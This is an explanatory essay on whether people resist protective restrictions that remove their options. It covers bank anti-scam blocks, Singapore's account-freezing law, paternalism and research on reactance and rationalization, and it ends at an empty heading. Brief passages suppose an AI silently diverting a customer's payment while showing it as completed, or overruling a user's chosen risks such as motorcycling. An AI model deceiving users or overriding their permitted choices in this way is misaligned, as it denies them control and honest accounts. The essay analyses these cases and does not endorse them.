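# Would people resist an AI that protects them by removing their options?

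## What it means for an AI to protect people by removing options

An AI system can protect a person from a bad choice either by advising against it or by making it impossible. Banks run software that stops suspicious payments, some cars can automatically keep to the speed limit, and chatbots refuse requests when an answer might hurt the person who asked. People sometimes react badly to losing an option for their own good. Long before AI, psychologists, economists and philosophers studied such restrictions imposed by officials, experimenters and parents, and most of what is known about how people react comes from that work.

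Suppose a bank customer is about to send her savings to a man she met online, and the bank's AI system rates him a likely fraudster. The system can warn her and then let the payment go through, ask her to confirm a second time, hold the payment for three days, or block it outright. It can also divert the money to a holding account while her screen shows a completed transfer.

The example is close to current practice. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) describes banks using more AI against scams in which customers authorise the payments themselves, because stopping a scam after the money has gone is often too late. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (2025), Sun, a minister of state, asked Singapore's parliament for a power to freeze victims' accounts. Sun said that such payments accounted for 86% of the country's scam reports and 94% of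 losses in the first nine months of 2024. Sun also described a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man who claimed to work on an oil rig and promised to marry her. She kept paying after the police and her family told her it was a scam.

Since July 2025, an Act of Parliament has allowed police in Singapore to order banks to suspend a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit for 30 days, with up to five extensions. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out the terms. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk* (2026) describes a victim who lost about S$600,000 over three or four years and stopped only when the police issued such an order. Because a police officer makes the decision, the Singapore record is evidence about the restriction itself but not about a machine imposing it.

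### Soft and hard interventions

A soft intervention leaves every option open. The warning and the second confirmation are both soft, though the confirmation takes the customer a few extra seconds. Both are nudges in the sense that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made standard: changes in how a choice is presented that predictably alter behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing what it costs. Sunstein (2024) counts recommendations and warnings as nudges but excludes fines, taxes and subsidies, because they attach material incentives to the choice. A fee on risky transfers would therefore be neither a nudge nor a removal, since the customer could still make the transfer but would have to pay more to do it.

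A hard intervention removes an option. The block stops one payment. A ban removes an option by rule for everyone it covers, and a mandate requires one action, such as wearing a seat belt, and so rules out the alternative. Some hard interventions come with an override, which lets the restricted person set the restriction aside in a given case, for example by pressing a button marked "send anyway". If the override is easy enough to use, the block is effectively a stern warning.

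The delay is harder to classify, but it is best treated as a temporary hard intervention because it can remove an option that matters to the customer. Until 2024, a British bank that received a valid payment order could warn the customer but generally had to carry the order out, as Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*. Under rules in force since 30 October 2024, the bank may hold certain payments for up to a further 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party, according to the law firm CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. This gives a customer in no hurry time to reconsider. But if she believes that her fiancé needs bail money tonight, the bank has removed the option she cared about, which was paying tonight.

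Silent diversion removes the option as completely as the block does, and adds deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a similar case, in which a husband replaces his sleeping pills with cough medicine so that his wife cannot use the pills to harm herself. The customer cannot resist a restriction she does not know about, so her silence does not show that she accepts it, and any anger would come only after she finds out.

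The same entry gives the usual definition of paternalism, which is interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. Singapore's banks offer a feature called Money Lock, which lets customers put part of their savings beyond the reach of digital transfers. A customer who uses it loses an option, but this isn't paternalism because she consented. A mere warning also falls outside the definition because it doesn't interfere with anything, although Thaler and Sunstein call their programme of nudges "libertarian paternalism". Sunstein favours nudges, but in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* he also sees a place for some mandates and bans, such as compulsory seat belts.

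Philosophers also distinguish hard from soft paternalism, but in a different sense. A soft paternalist would interfere only to make sure that a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, one may seize a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge if there is no other way to warn him, but if he knows about the damage and still wants to cross, one must let him. So a soft paternalist can defend a hard intervention such as blocking the customer's payment, at least until the customer understands what the bank knows and still wants to pay. Singapore's law ends up near this position. Sun (2025), closing the *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, turned down a suggestion to let individuals opt out, but stressed that an order lapses after its last extension even if the person is still set on paying. From then on, Sun said, the responsibility lies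 with the individual.

### What "it helps" can mean

A restriction can help by an outside measure, such as the money still in the customer's account a year later, or deaths per mile driven. It can also help in the later judgment of the person restricted. The woman in Sun's story eventually accepted that the man had deceived her, and would presumably have been glad of a block, though people may also talk themselves into liking a restriction they have had to live with. Or it can help only in the restrictor's judgment, as when a bank blocks a payment because of a high fraud score, but the payee is the customer's nephew.

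The philosophical definition of paternalism requires only this last sense, in which the restrictor believes the restriction is beneficial, whether or not it is. Self-interest can also influence that belief. Gilfix and Gicqueau warn in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that a documented AI alert can become evidence in a lawsuit about what a bank knew before it released a suspect payment. This gives the bank a reason to block the payment that is unrelated to the customer's welfare.

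Outside measures can also miss a loss of control. If running one's own affairs is part of a good life, as many philosophers think, then a customer who keeps her savings but loses her say over them is worse off in that respect. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI designed to support human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for their longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. It leaves both questions open, but it distinguishes guidance that users authorise from goals that somebody else defines or enforces for them.

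The fraud victim is an easy case in one respect. She wants a husband or a return on her money, and the payment will bring her neither, so blocking it corrects her means without overruling her ends. Philosophers call this weak paternalism. If an AI stopped her from riding a motorcycle because she ought to care more about safety than about the pleasure of riding, it would be overruling her ends, which is strong paternalism. There is much less reason to expect that she would later agree with that.

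Resistance to a helpful restriction is puzzling only if the restriction helps by an independent measure or in the person's own judgment. If only the institution imposing it, such as a bank, believes it helps, resisting may be sensible.

### Three reasons to resist

When a bank blocks a customer's payment to a man she is sure is genuine, she may doubt that the block benefits her. She may also object to losing the freedom to do what she likes with her own money, even waste it. Or she may distrust the bank and suspect that it is protecting itself. An angry customer will often have all three objections at once.

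When an AI removes people's options, those who say they distrust the AI may well mean the people behind it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's built-in constraints coerce its users, the primary coercer is the person or organisation that set the constraints, and the AI is only the means. In Singapore, a bill of September 2026 would let a computer program, including one that uses AI, issue binding directions to online services about scam content. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, told parliament that the head of the agency using the program would be responsible for it.

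These reasons are hard to separate. Suppose researchers show a warning to half of their participants and a block to the other half, and the block makes people angrier. The difference could come from losing freedom, but it could also come from doubt about the benefit, because if the AI is wrong, a block harms the customer more than a warning does. It could also come from distrust, because a bank that blocks may look like it has something to gain. To isolate the lost freedom, the researchers have to get both groups to believe equally in the benefit and trust the restrictor equally, and then vary only whether the option remains available. Isolating doubt or distrust likewise requires holding the other two reasons fixed.

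An experiment about getting up early came fairly close to this standard. In *Do Self-Committers Mind Commitment by Others*, Uhl (2010) offered students money to return to the laboratory the next morning, falling in steps from €17.50 for the earliest arrivals to €4 for the latest. Each student picked a time slot, then chose either to commit to it and earn nothing if she was late, or to stay free to come later for less money. Another student, without knowing which option she preferred, also made this choice for her. She could then spend a few cents of her own money to raise or cut the other student's earnings.

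The participants who bound themselves are revealing because they had shown that they thought the commitment worth having. Everyone also knew that the other student could earn a reward by pleasing them, so they had little reason to suspect malice. Uhl found that self-binders and freedom-keepers judged the restriction differently, as one would expect if people care about consequences, but most of the difference came from the clear judgments of those who wanted to stay free. Uhl detected a norm against interfering with other people's liberty even among the self-binders.

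In *Paternalism with hindsight*, Kataria, Levati and Uhl (2014) found that participants punished people who restricted their choice, but in hindsight did so only if the restriction had left them worse off. To account for distrust, Kataria and colleagues controlled statistically for whether participants thought the restrictor meant well, and they report that the finding held. This control is useful but weaker than fixing the motive by design, because someone who has just lost money may change her opinion of the person responsible.

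### From complaint to repeal

The mildest form of resistance is complaint, including formal appeals. The next is avoidance, where customers stop making the kinds of payment that trigger the alarm. Customers can work around the restriction by using cash, a crypto exchange or a relative's account. Singapore's legislators asked whether the freeze would extend to crypto exchanges and e-wallets, and whether it would bind a third party who sends the money for the victim. For now, it doesn't extend to exchanges or e-wallets, and it binds a third party only if that person is also a victim. Customers can also leave the bank, or organise, lobby and vote until a legislature repeals the rule.

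Some people resist even soft interventions. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) found that most participants accepted such measures from government. To avoid being steered, however, some refused the choice the government was promoting, even though they would have made it without the intervention.

The value of a finding depends on which of these forms the researchers could observe. Surveys record opinions, usually from people who are not yet under the restriction. About 90% of respondents to Singapore's public consultation supported the freezing power, while a minority objected on grounds of autonomy. Some supporters recalled relatives and friends who had lost money, so they were picturing the order being used on somebody else. The customer in the middle of a romance scam might answer differently.

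A laboratory choice involves a real restriction and real money, but the sums are small. Uhl's students had 50 cents each to spend on their verdicts. The advantage of the laboratory is control. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) used an experiment in *What Motivates Paternalism* because actual policies with paternalistic elements generally also affect third parties, and because people usually disagree about whether those policies work.

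Real cases involve full stakes but lack experimental control. Sun expected the police to issue five to ten orders a month. By 15 February 2026, seven and a half months in, they had issued 12, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police agreed. These requests hardly count as resistance, since people need money for basics such as groceries. The police lifted one order early because they judged the danger past. Two others ran to the legal limit of about six months, which hints that some victims stay unpersuaded for that long. The ministry did not report how many people appealed or found workarounds, and 12 cases are too few to settle much.

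### Protecting the person and protecting others

Freezing the customer's account protects other people as well as her. Sun pointed out that spouses, children and parents often have to support a victim, and some victims ask the government for financial help. The freeze can also burden people it was never meant to protect, because the orders cover joint accounts. Even the safer joint accounts are included, because the banks said that exempting them would be operationally difficult.

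Many mandates protect both the person they restrict and other people. A speed limiter, for example, protects the driver and pedestrians. A driver may accept it for the pedestrians' sake or resent being restricted for other people's safety, so neither reaction reveals much about how she would respond to a restriction purely for her own good. On the strict definition, such a rule is not paternalistic, because the driver's welfare is not the only reason for it. The long record of safety laws is therefore only partly relevant to the fraud case.

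Researchers have four views of how the customer will react when the bank blocks her payment. Psychologists who study reactance, the urge to regain a threatened freedom, hold that losing the option is enough to make her resist, even when the loss does her good. Others expect her resistance to fade once the block is certain and in place, because people come to see what they cannot change as reasonable. A more economic view is that she weighs what the block saves her against the control she gives up, and resists if the control matters more to her. Those who study legitimacy expect her reaction to depend on who blocked the payment and whether the procedure was fair.

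## The view that losing an option provokes resistance even when the loss is beneficial

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. It predicts that the bank customer will resist the block because it takes away her choice, regardless of how the payment would have affected her savings. Evidence that the man is a swindler might change her mind about paying him, but she would still have lost the choice.

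### Brehm's theory

In the handbook chapter *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) divide the process into four steps. A person has a freedom, something threatens or eliminates it, reactance arises, and she tries to restore the freedom. A freedom in Brehm's sense is something she knows she can do and feels capable of doing. The customer has sent money from her account for years, so she has the freedom to make transfers. If her account had never allowed transfers abroad, the theory would predict little reactance when the bank refused one.

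A ban eliminates a freedom, while a pushy adviser only threatens it. Help can also threaten a person's freedom if they feel pressed to return the favour, and people in that position sometimes show reactance. Reactance theory therefore makes no exception for restrictions that benefit a person.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the restricted thing, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21 and made them too young to drink legally. Because the law covered a whole age group at once, there was no randomly chosen comparison group, and the students' drinking may have changed for other reasons. People who can't do the restricted thing may encourage others to do it, become hostile to whoever imposed the restriction, or want the lost option more than before.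 The customer could send the money through a relative, criticize the bank to her friends, or become even more certain that the man is right for her.

According to the theory, reactance is stronger when the freedom is important to the person, when nothing else would meet the same need, when she loses a larger share of her freedoms, and when the threat is more severe. The evidence for these claims is uneven. Several experiments support the claim about severity, and people also resist more when they can tell that someone is trying to persuade them. One early experiment supported Brehm's claim about the share of freedoms lost, a later one did not, and few researchers have tested it since. There has also been little research on whether a substitute softens the reaction, which would be useful for a bank to know because it can often offer one, such as a smaller payment.

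In a 2021 study that the chapter describes, Rosenberg and Siegel found that a controlling message provoked more reactance than a supportive one when participants had felt safe and certain beforehand, but not when they had felt uncertain. If this also applies to fraud, a bank will meet the most resistance from victims who have no doubts.

Brehm also expected some people to give up. When every attempt to regain the lost option fails, reactance can turn into a sense of defeat, much like learned helplessness, in which people stop trying to change their situation. A customer who stops complaining after a week of angry calls may have given up but still disagree with the bank.

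### Anger and negative thoughts

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its effects, such as a rise in the appeal of whatever they had taken away. In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four models of reactance itself. In the best model, reactance was a blend of anger and negative thoughts too intertwined to treat as separate reactions. Researchers now usually measure the anger with four questions. To measure the thoughts, some have coders judge what participants write down, while others ask participants to rate their own thinking.

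A 2013 meta-analysis by Rains supported treating reactance as a blend of anger and negative thoughts, and the feeling of being threatened as a separate, earlier step that leads to them. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested this order in a web experiment with 955 people and found that it fitted the data better than the logical alternatives.

Dillard and Shen designed their measure for persuasive messages. Many researchers who study restrictions prefer the Salzburg State Reactance Scale, whose ten questions cover emotions, negative attitudes and aggressive intentions. A few have recorded heart rate, but most of the evidence is people's own reports of how annoyed they are, and a rule can annoy people for reasons unrelated to freedom.

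### How much difference pushy wording makes

Most experiments on reactance compare people's reactions to messages. Typically, some participants read advice full of words like "must" and "should", and others read similar advice with "perhaps" and "maybe". Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, pooled 33 such studies from 2005 to 2024. The correlation between more threatening language and reactance was .20, compared with .21 for anger alone and .17 for negative thoughts. Whether a message stressed gains or losses made no significant difference.

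A correlation of .20 is small. The wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in reactance. If one person reads the forceful version and another reads the mild one, the first will be more reactant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

The next link, from reactance to persuasion, is about as weak. The message was less persuasive to people who were angrier (a correlation of −.23) or had more negative thoughts (−.18). Multiplying the two links for anger gives a correlation of about −.05, a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry. Only a large study could detect a correlation that small. Even this may overstate the effect, because people who already disagree with a message may get angry at it for that reason.

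The results behind these averages vary widely. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 samples with 10,658 participants, all from research on health messages. The results broadly fitted the theory but varied significantly between studies, partly with participants' age and gender. *Ditch the directives*, Hong Kong Baptist University's account of Li and Shi's work, reports that reactance was stronger to text than to richer formats such as video, and stronger when messages concerned habitual behaviour. If the same holds for restrictions, a terse text alert about a payment the customer makes every week would provoke particularly strong reactance.

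The university also describes forceful language as driving audiences to do the exact opposite of what they are told. Li and Shi's averages show only that angrier people are less persuaded, not that they move the other way. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) drew the same distinction in another meta-analysis, *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, and found no sign in the pooled studies that the messages backfire.

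Some single experiments do find true boomerang effects. In a 1991 study by Bensley and Wu, college students drank more after forceful messages against drinking than after mild ones. In a 2018 British experiment, heavy drinkers who read that they should not exceed the recommended limits drank more over the following week than those who read that they should stay within them. The researchers suspected reactance but had not measured it. In both studies, alcohol was still available to the participants, so those who rebelled could do so by drinking more.

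### "Do not" and "do"

The British group followed its 2018 experiment with five more, which came close to holding the benefit of a request constant. Participants imagined a doctor telling them either that they should drink within the recommended limits or that they should not drink more than those limits. The two requests demand the same behaviour for the same reason.

Advice phrased as "should not" usually annoyed people more than advice phrased as "should". When 71 people imagined a doctor advising them about time on the internet, average reactance on a seven-point scale was 4.37 for "should not" and 3.63 for "should". In the second experiment, 111 students rated how likely they were to follow advice about alcohol. They were less willing to follow the "should not" advice, and the gap was wider when the advice came from a doctor than from a relative. The researchers suggest that a doctor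 seems to have more power to restrict people.

In the third experiment, the researchers also asked participants whether the advice was fair, legitimate and reasonable. Participants considered the advice less legitimate when it said "should not", and after the researchers controlled for this, the wording no longer predicted reactance. This fits the idea that a prohibition annoys people because it seems like an overreach. But the researchers measured legitimacy without varying it, so participants may instead have called the advice unfair because it had annoyed them. The experiment also had only 38 participants, and the researchers assigned the wording to whole classes.

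The fourth experiment produced the biggest gap, 4.47 against 3.11, but its design was odd. Students named a healthy action they should do or an unhealthy one they should not do, then imagined a doctor telling them "to carry out the action". Taken literally, this meant that students who had named smoking imagined a doctor recommending cigarettes, so it is unsurprising that they found the instruction less legitimate.

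The fifth experiment, on red meat, had 247 participants and found no overall difference between the two wordings. "Should not" provoked more reactance among people in the comparison group, but not among those who had first written about a value that mattered to them. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people take a prohibition less personally just after being reminded of their values.

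Together, the experiments make it likely that a prohibition irritates people more than an equivalent positive request. But the doctors in them were all imaginary and could not stop anyone from drinking.

### Vaccination mandates

Research on compulsory vaccination comes closer to option removal, because a mandate rules out staying unvaccinated. In *Vaccination policy reactance* (2021), Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues asked 993 Germans in June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, to imagine that vaccination would be either voluntary or compulsory. Average reactance on a seven-point scale was 3.44 under the mandate and 2.54 under the voluntary policy. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the effect of forceful wording in Li and Shi's meta-analysis.

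The average hides opposite reactions from people who opposed mandates and people who supported them. Among opponents who had read nothing about why high vaccination rates are useful, the mandate raised reactance by about 4.3 points on a 1-to-7 scale. The voluntary policy annoyed supporters more than the mandate did.

Brehm's theory does not easily explain the supporters' reactions, because a voluntary policy takes no option away from them. Three of the four questions were about how frustrated, annoyed and disturbed participants felt, and people can feel this way about any policy they think is wrong. Some of the opponents' "reactance" was probably ordinary disagreement too. In the surveys that Sprengholz and colleagues ran in Germany and the United States, confidence that the vaccine was safe predicted support for a mandate better than anything else they measured. In the American survey, it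 was about twice as strong a predictor as libertarian values. Many opponents may therefore have objected mainly because they doubted that the vaccine would do them good.

In *Reactance revisited*, Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021) asked some participants to imagine compulsory vaccination, with a €2,000 fine for refusing in the German study. They asked others to imagine that the vaccine was so scarce that they would have to wait for it. Among both 973 Germans and 1,394 Americans, the mandate annoyed people who did not want the vaccine, while scarcity annoyed those who did. This supports Brehm's claim that people react more strongly when the lost freedom matters more to them, but the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that people dislike not getting what they want.

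To separate the two, researchers need to study people who lose an option they would not have used. A representative survey of 3,306 Germans offers some evidence. Even respondents who would adopt a greener lifestyle voluntarily objected strongly to enforced limits on carbon-heavy lifestyles because the limits restrict freedom. In the vaccination experiments, however, people who already intended to get the vaccine minded the mandate least. The results may differ because vaccination takes a few minutes while lifestyle rules apply every day, which would fit Li and Shi's finding about habitual behaviour. Neither case is strictly paternalistic, since vaccination and lower emissions also protect other people.

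### Spillover to other behaviour

Reactance theory predicts that people who can't recover one freedom may assert another. Sprengholz and colleagues tested this by asking participants in Germany whether they would get a flu shot, which would remain voluntary. The researchers estimated that among opponents who had read no explanation, reactance to the COVID-19 mandate lowered the intention to get a flu shot by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Among supporters who had read no explanation, the mandate raised it by 0.29 points.

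They then asked 579 Americans what they would do if a mandate were imposed on either all adults or only health workers. Opponents of mandates felt some reactance even when the rule covered only health workers, but more when it covered all adults. The more reactance people felt, the more they intended to resist, especially in less demanding ways. Based on the published regression, someone with the highest possible reactance would score about 5.5 out of 7 on willingness to sign a petition, but only 3.6 on willingness to join a demonstration.

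Other precautions varied little with anger. On a scale where 7 means always wearing a mask in shops, the same regression gives about 7 for the calmest participants and 6.3 for the angriest. The drop for flu shots is much larger, from 5.3 to 2.2. However, all the Americans imagined a mandate, so there was no comparison group without one. Many people who get angry about compulsory vaccination probably never wanted a flu shot.

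The scarcity experiment has a similar weakness. Participants who felt more reactance about a shortage of COVID-19 vaccine wanted an unrelated chickenpox vaccine more, and those who felt more reactance about a mandate wanted it less. They seem to have been asserting one freedom to make up for losing another, but the people most upset by a shortage are also those who like vaccines most, so they might have wanted the chickenpox vaccine anyway. The researchers also describe the effects as rather small, though they add that small changes can matter across a whole population.

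### A mandatory scheme that provoked little reactance

Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues (2019), in *Turning Restriction Into Change*, told 109 students at the University of Salzburg about a plan to make the university greener. Students would do chores such as collecting rubbish, composting and turning off the lights in the evening. One group heard that taking part was voluntary, a second that it was compulsory, and a third that it was compulsory for a six-month trial. Everyone believed the plan was real.

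Neither compulsory version of the plan raised reactance significantly. The two compulsory groups averaged 2.28 and 2.51 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.13 for the volunteers. Students in the compulsory groups were also not significantly more inclined to take action against the plan.

This is weak evidence against Brehm because the groups were small. The larger of the two gaps, 0.38 points, is again about 0.4 standard deviations, the size of the effect in the German vaccination experiment. Sprengholz and colleagues had hundreds of participants, enough to detect an effect of that size. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues had 33 to 43 students in each group and would miss it more often than not. When they repeated the experiment with 65 students and a stronger reminder that the scheme was compulsory, reactance was clearly higher in the compulsory group (2.21 against 1.64).

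In the repeat experiment, students facing compulsory chores were significantly more inclined to resist, for instance by complaining to a university committee, but their inclination was still weak, averaging only 1.61 on a scale where 1 means "not at all". As with vaccination, people's reactions depended partly on their views of the goal. In the first experiment, students who cared about the environment rated the chores more highly when they were compulsory, while those who cared less rated them lower.

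### Recommendations, defaults and mandates

If reactance depends on how much freedom a person loses, a mandate should provoke more of it than a default, and a default more than a recommendation. Bruns and Perino (2023), in *The role of autonomy and reactance for nudging*, compared all three as ways to get people to contribute to climate protection. Participants felt that the mandate threatened their freedom most, followed by the default, even though they could opt out of it, and then the recommendation.

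Behaviour did not follow the same order. *Point at, Nudge, or Push Private Provisions to a Public Good?* (2018) reports an online experiment in which the same researchers recommended a contribution, set it as the default, or made it a compulsory minimum. All three made people more likely to contribute that amount. The compulsory minimum had this effect partly because anyone who wanted to give less had to raise their contribution to it. Participants could have protested by giving only the minimum, but the experiment shows no sign that enough of them did so to defeat the rule.

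Bruns (2019) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Environmental Policy* that defaults can reduce contributions from people who are already highly motivated to contribute, compared with either a recommendation or a compulsory minimum. So the intervention that people found most threatening was not the one with the worst effect on behaviour. A bank that judges its safeguards by the number of angry calls could be wrong about which ones are failing.

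### Who reacts most

Some people seem to resent almost any restriction. Psychologists call this tendency trait reactance and measure it with questionnaires such as the 14-item Hong scale, in which people rate their agreement with statements like "I find contradicting others stimulating". Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Soveri and colleagues in which a message about compulsory COVID-19 vaccination provoked more reactance than one about voluntary vaccination, but only among people who scored high on the trait.

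The most practical evidence comes from psychotherapy, where patients high in trait reactance tend to follow advice less and benefit less from treatment. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found that these patients did better with less directive therapists, a large effect of 0.79 standard deviations. This suggests that a bank might do well to treat a stubborn customer differently from a confused one. But a less directive therapist still leaves the patient free to choose, so the finding is about tone and doesn't directly show how people respond to blocks.

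Some critics, including Brehm in later work with Anca Miron, doubt that the trait exists. They argue that the questionnaires predict little and may only identify people who are often in a bad mood. They treat reactance as a temporary state that nearly anyone can enter if the lost freedom is important enough. On their view, a bank would learn more by asking the customer what the payment means to her than by profiling her personality.

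### From a pushy message to a removed option

The theory covers both threatened and eliminated freedoms, but nearly all the measured effects concern threats, and applying them to eliminated freedoms requires a large inference. People do not always feel most threatened by the most coercive proposal. Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks had 623 people read an article about transport and climate change that called either for individuals to change their behaviour or for new policies. Readers felt a greater threat to their freedom from the appeal to individuals, even though a policy can compel people and an appeal can't. Perhaps people mind being singled out more than facing a rule that applies to everybody. Or perhaps a policy in an article seems remote, and drivers would feel differently once it affected their own street.

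Few of these experiments removed a real option. The patients had no real doctor, the vaccine mandates were hypothetical, and the Salzburg students learned before they left that there were no compulsory chores. Sprengholz and colleagues argue that a real mandate would provoke more reactance than an imagined one, which is plausible, but they did not test it. In Uhl's early-rising experiment, students did lose an option, with money at stake, and most of the disapproval came from those who had wanted to keep that option. In the vaccination studies, the reaction was also concentrated among people who valued the option they stood to lose.

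Resistance also undermines a warning more easily than a block. A warning works only if the customer heeds it, so even mild annoyance can make it fail. A block stops the payment even if she is angry, and her anger matters only if she finds another way to pay, moves to another bank, or campaigns against the rule, all of which take more effort than ignoring a message. Evidence from the Salzburg students and the Americans who would sign a petition but not march suggests that most people would not be angry enough to go that far, although neither group was trying to get money to a fiancé. If the flu-shot results reflect a real spillover, the block may also make her more likely to ignore an ordinary warning from the bank later.

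## The view that resistance fades once a restriction is certain and in place

The customer may be furious on the day the bank blocks her payment and find the block reasonable a month later. Similarly, people once argued fiercely over laws that made seat belts compulsory, and hardly anyone does now. Some psychologists think this change is normal and call it rationalization. In their view, people who believe they are stuck with a restriction come to see it as better than they first thought, or the lost freedom as less important. If they are right, reactance is mainly a response to restrictions that people think they might still escape.

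### Why certainty might matter

The idea came out of a contradiction between two lines of research. Reactance researchers had found that people fight restrictions and want the lost option more, while other psychologists had found that people talk themselves into liking whatever they are about to get. For example, *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) found that people rationalized political outcomes they expected, even though they were not responsible for those outcomes.

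Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, pointed out that researchers had studied reactance and rationalization in different situations. In reactance experiments, people usually had a way around the restriction. Participants in a 1966 experiment, for example, wanted a record more after learning that they could not have it as a gift, but they could still buy it. In rationalization studies, the event had usually already happened or was certain to happen.

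Laurin and colleagues therefore proposed that people rationalize a restriction when it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, and resist it when it is not. A ban on old people driving would not be absolute if it let some of them continue, still needed approval, was hard for the police to enforce, or faced opponents who might get it repealed. By this definition, Singapore's restriction orders and British banks' 72-hour holds aren't absolute, because they are temporary. The restriction orders lapse after about six months at most.

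### The speed-limit and phone experiments

In the first of two experiments, 76 students read online that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that their government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the change would annoy them.

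Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did, and students who thought it awaited a vote viewed them less favourably. The evidence for both differences was weak, since chance alone would produce one as large as the first about 4% of the time and one as large as the second about 6% of the time. Both were clearer, and about equally large, among students who often drove in the city, and students who seldom drove showed neither. One would expect this if people were defending a freedom or accepting its loss, because students who seldom drove had little freedom to lose.

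A student might also conclude, without rationalizing anything, that a law certain to pass is sensible because it seems to have met no opposition. Laurin and colleagues designed their second experiment to rule this out. They told 258 Americans about the dangers of using a phone while driving and, except in the control groups, about a government plan to ban it. The ban was described as certain, very likely or somewhat likely to pass. Half of the participants read about the United States and half about India. A ban that is certain to pass in India gives the same reason to think such bans are sensible, but it doesn't restrict American drivers.

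Participants then rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving, and how much they would mind being unable to. Those who read about an American ban cared less about using a phone than those who read about an Indian one when the ban was certain to take effect, but more when it was only likely. Responses to the American ban were not noticeably different when it was very likely than when it was somewhat likely, so even a small chance that a ban won't happen seems enough to provoke reactance. The Indian ban is a good but imperfect control, because Americans may take a decision by American lawmakers as better evidence about American roads.

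These experiments are small; the first had about 25 students in each group. If certainty shifted attitudes by 0.4 standard deviations, roughly as much as the imagined vaccination mandate raised reactance in Germany, an experiment of this size would detect the shift less than a third of the time. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it.

The second experiment had about 32 people in each of eight groups, and its overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of its finer comparisons are weaker than they look, because Laurin and colleagues report three degrees of freedom for comparisons between two groups, which normally have one. With one degree of freedom, the Americans facing a certain ban still differ clearly from those reading about India, but their difference from the American control group becomes borderline (about a 6% probability by chance).

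Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* retested an older finding about rationalization. Researchers in 39 laboratories had 4,898 people write essays, some of them against their own opinions. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse such an essay will shift their opinions towards it so as to feel consistent. The main analyses did not support this prediction. The result is only limited evidence against Laurin and colleagues' idea, because the theory predicts rationalization in people who had a choice, and a ban that is certain leaves people without one.

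A bigger limitation is that both experiments varied only how certain the law was to pass. They did not test whether making a restriction complete or permanent affects how much people resist it, and neither law made anything impossible. A driver can still break a speed limit that was certain to pass, but the bank customer can't send a payment that the bank's computers block.

### Real rules in the week they began

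Kristin Laurin later surveyed people just before and just after real changes took effect, in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). The first change was San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Residents surveyed on the Tuesday after the ban began thought it less inconvenient, and less of an infringement on people's rights, than those surveyed on the Tuesday before.

The second change was an Ontario law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin twice asked 248 smokers how much of their smoking they did in such places. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that smokers whose second survey came after the law took effect gave a lower figure than in their first, while those whose second survey came just before it did not change their answers. The first group may have adjusted their memories so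 that the law seemed to take less from them. They may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal.

Laurin surveyed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 to test whether resistance fades simply because people find new rules less bad than they had feared. Attitudes to the presidency became more favourable in the days after it began, even among people who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the shift went along with a growing sense that the presidency was real, and did not depend on whether people had recently learned something that changed their opinion.

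A new president is not a restriction, and the bottle and smoking bans were meant partly or wholly to benefit others. But these studies improve on the student experiment because the changes were real and the surveys were only days apart, which gave people little time to learn about life under the new rule. Laurin concludes that opinion polls taken before a policy begins will overestimate opposition to it afterwards.

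### Rules about to start and rules a year old

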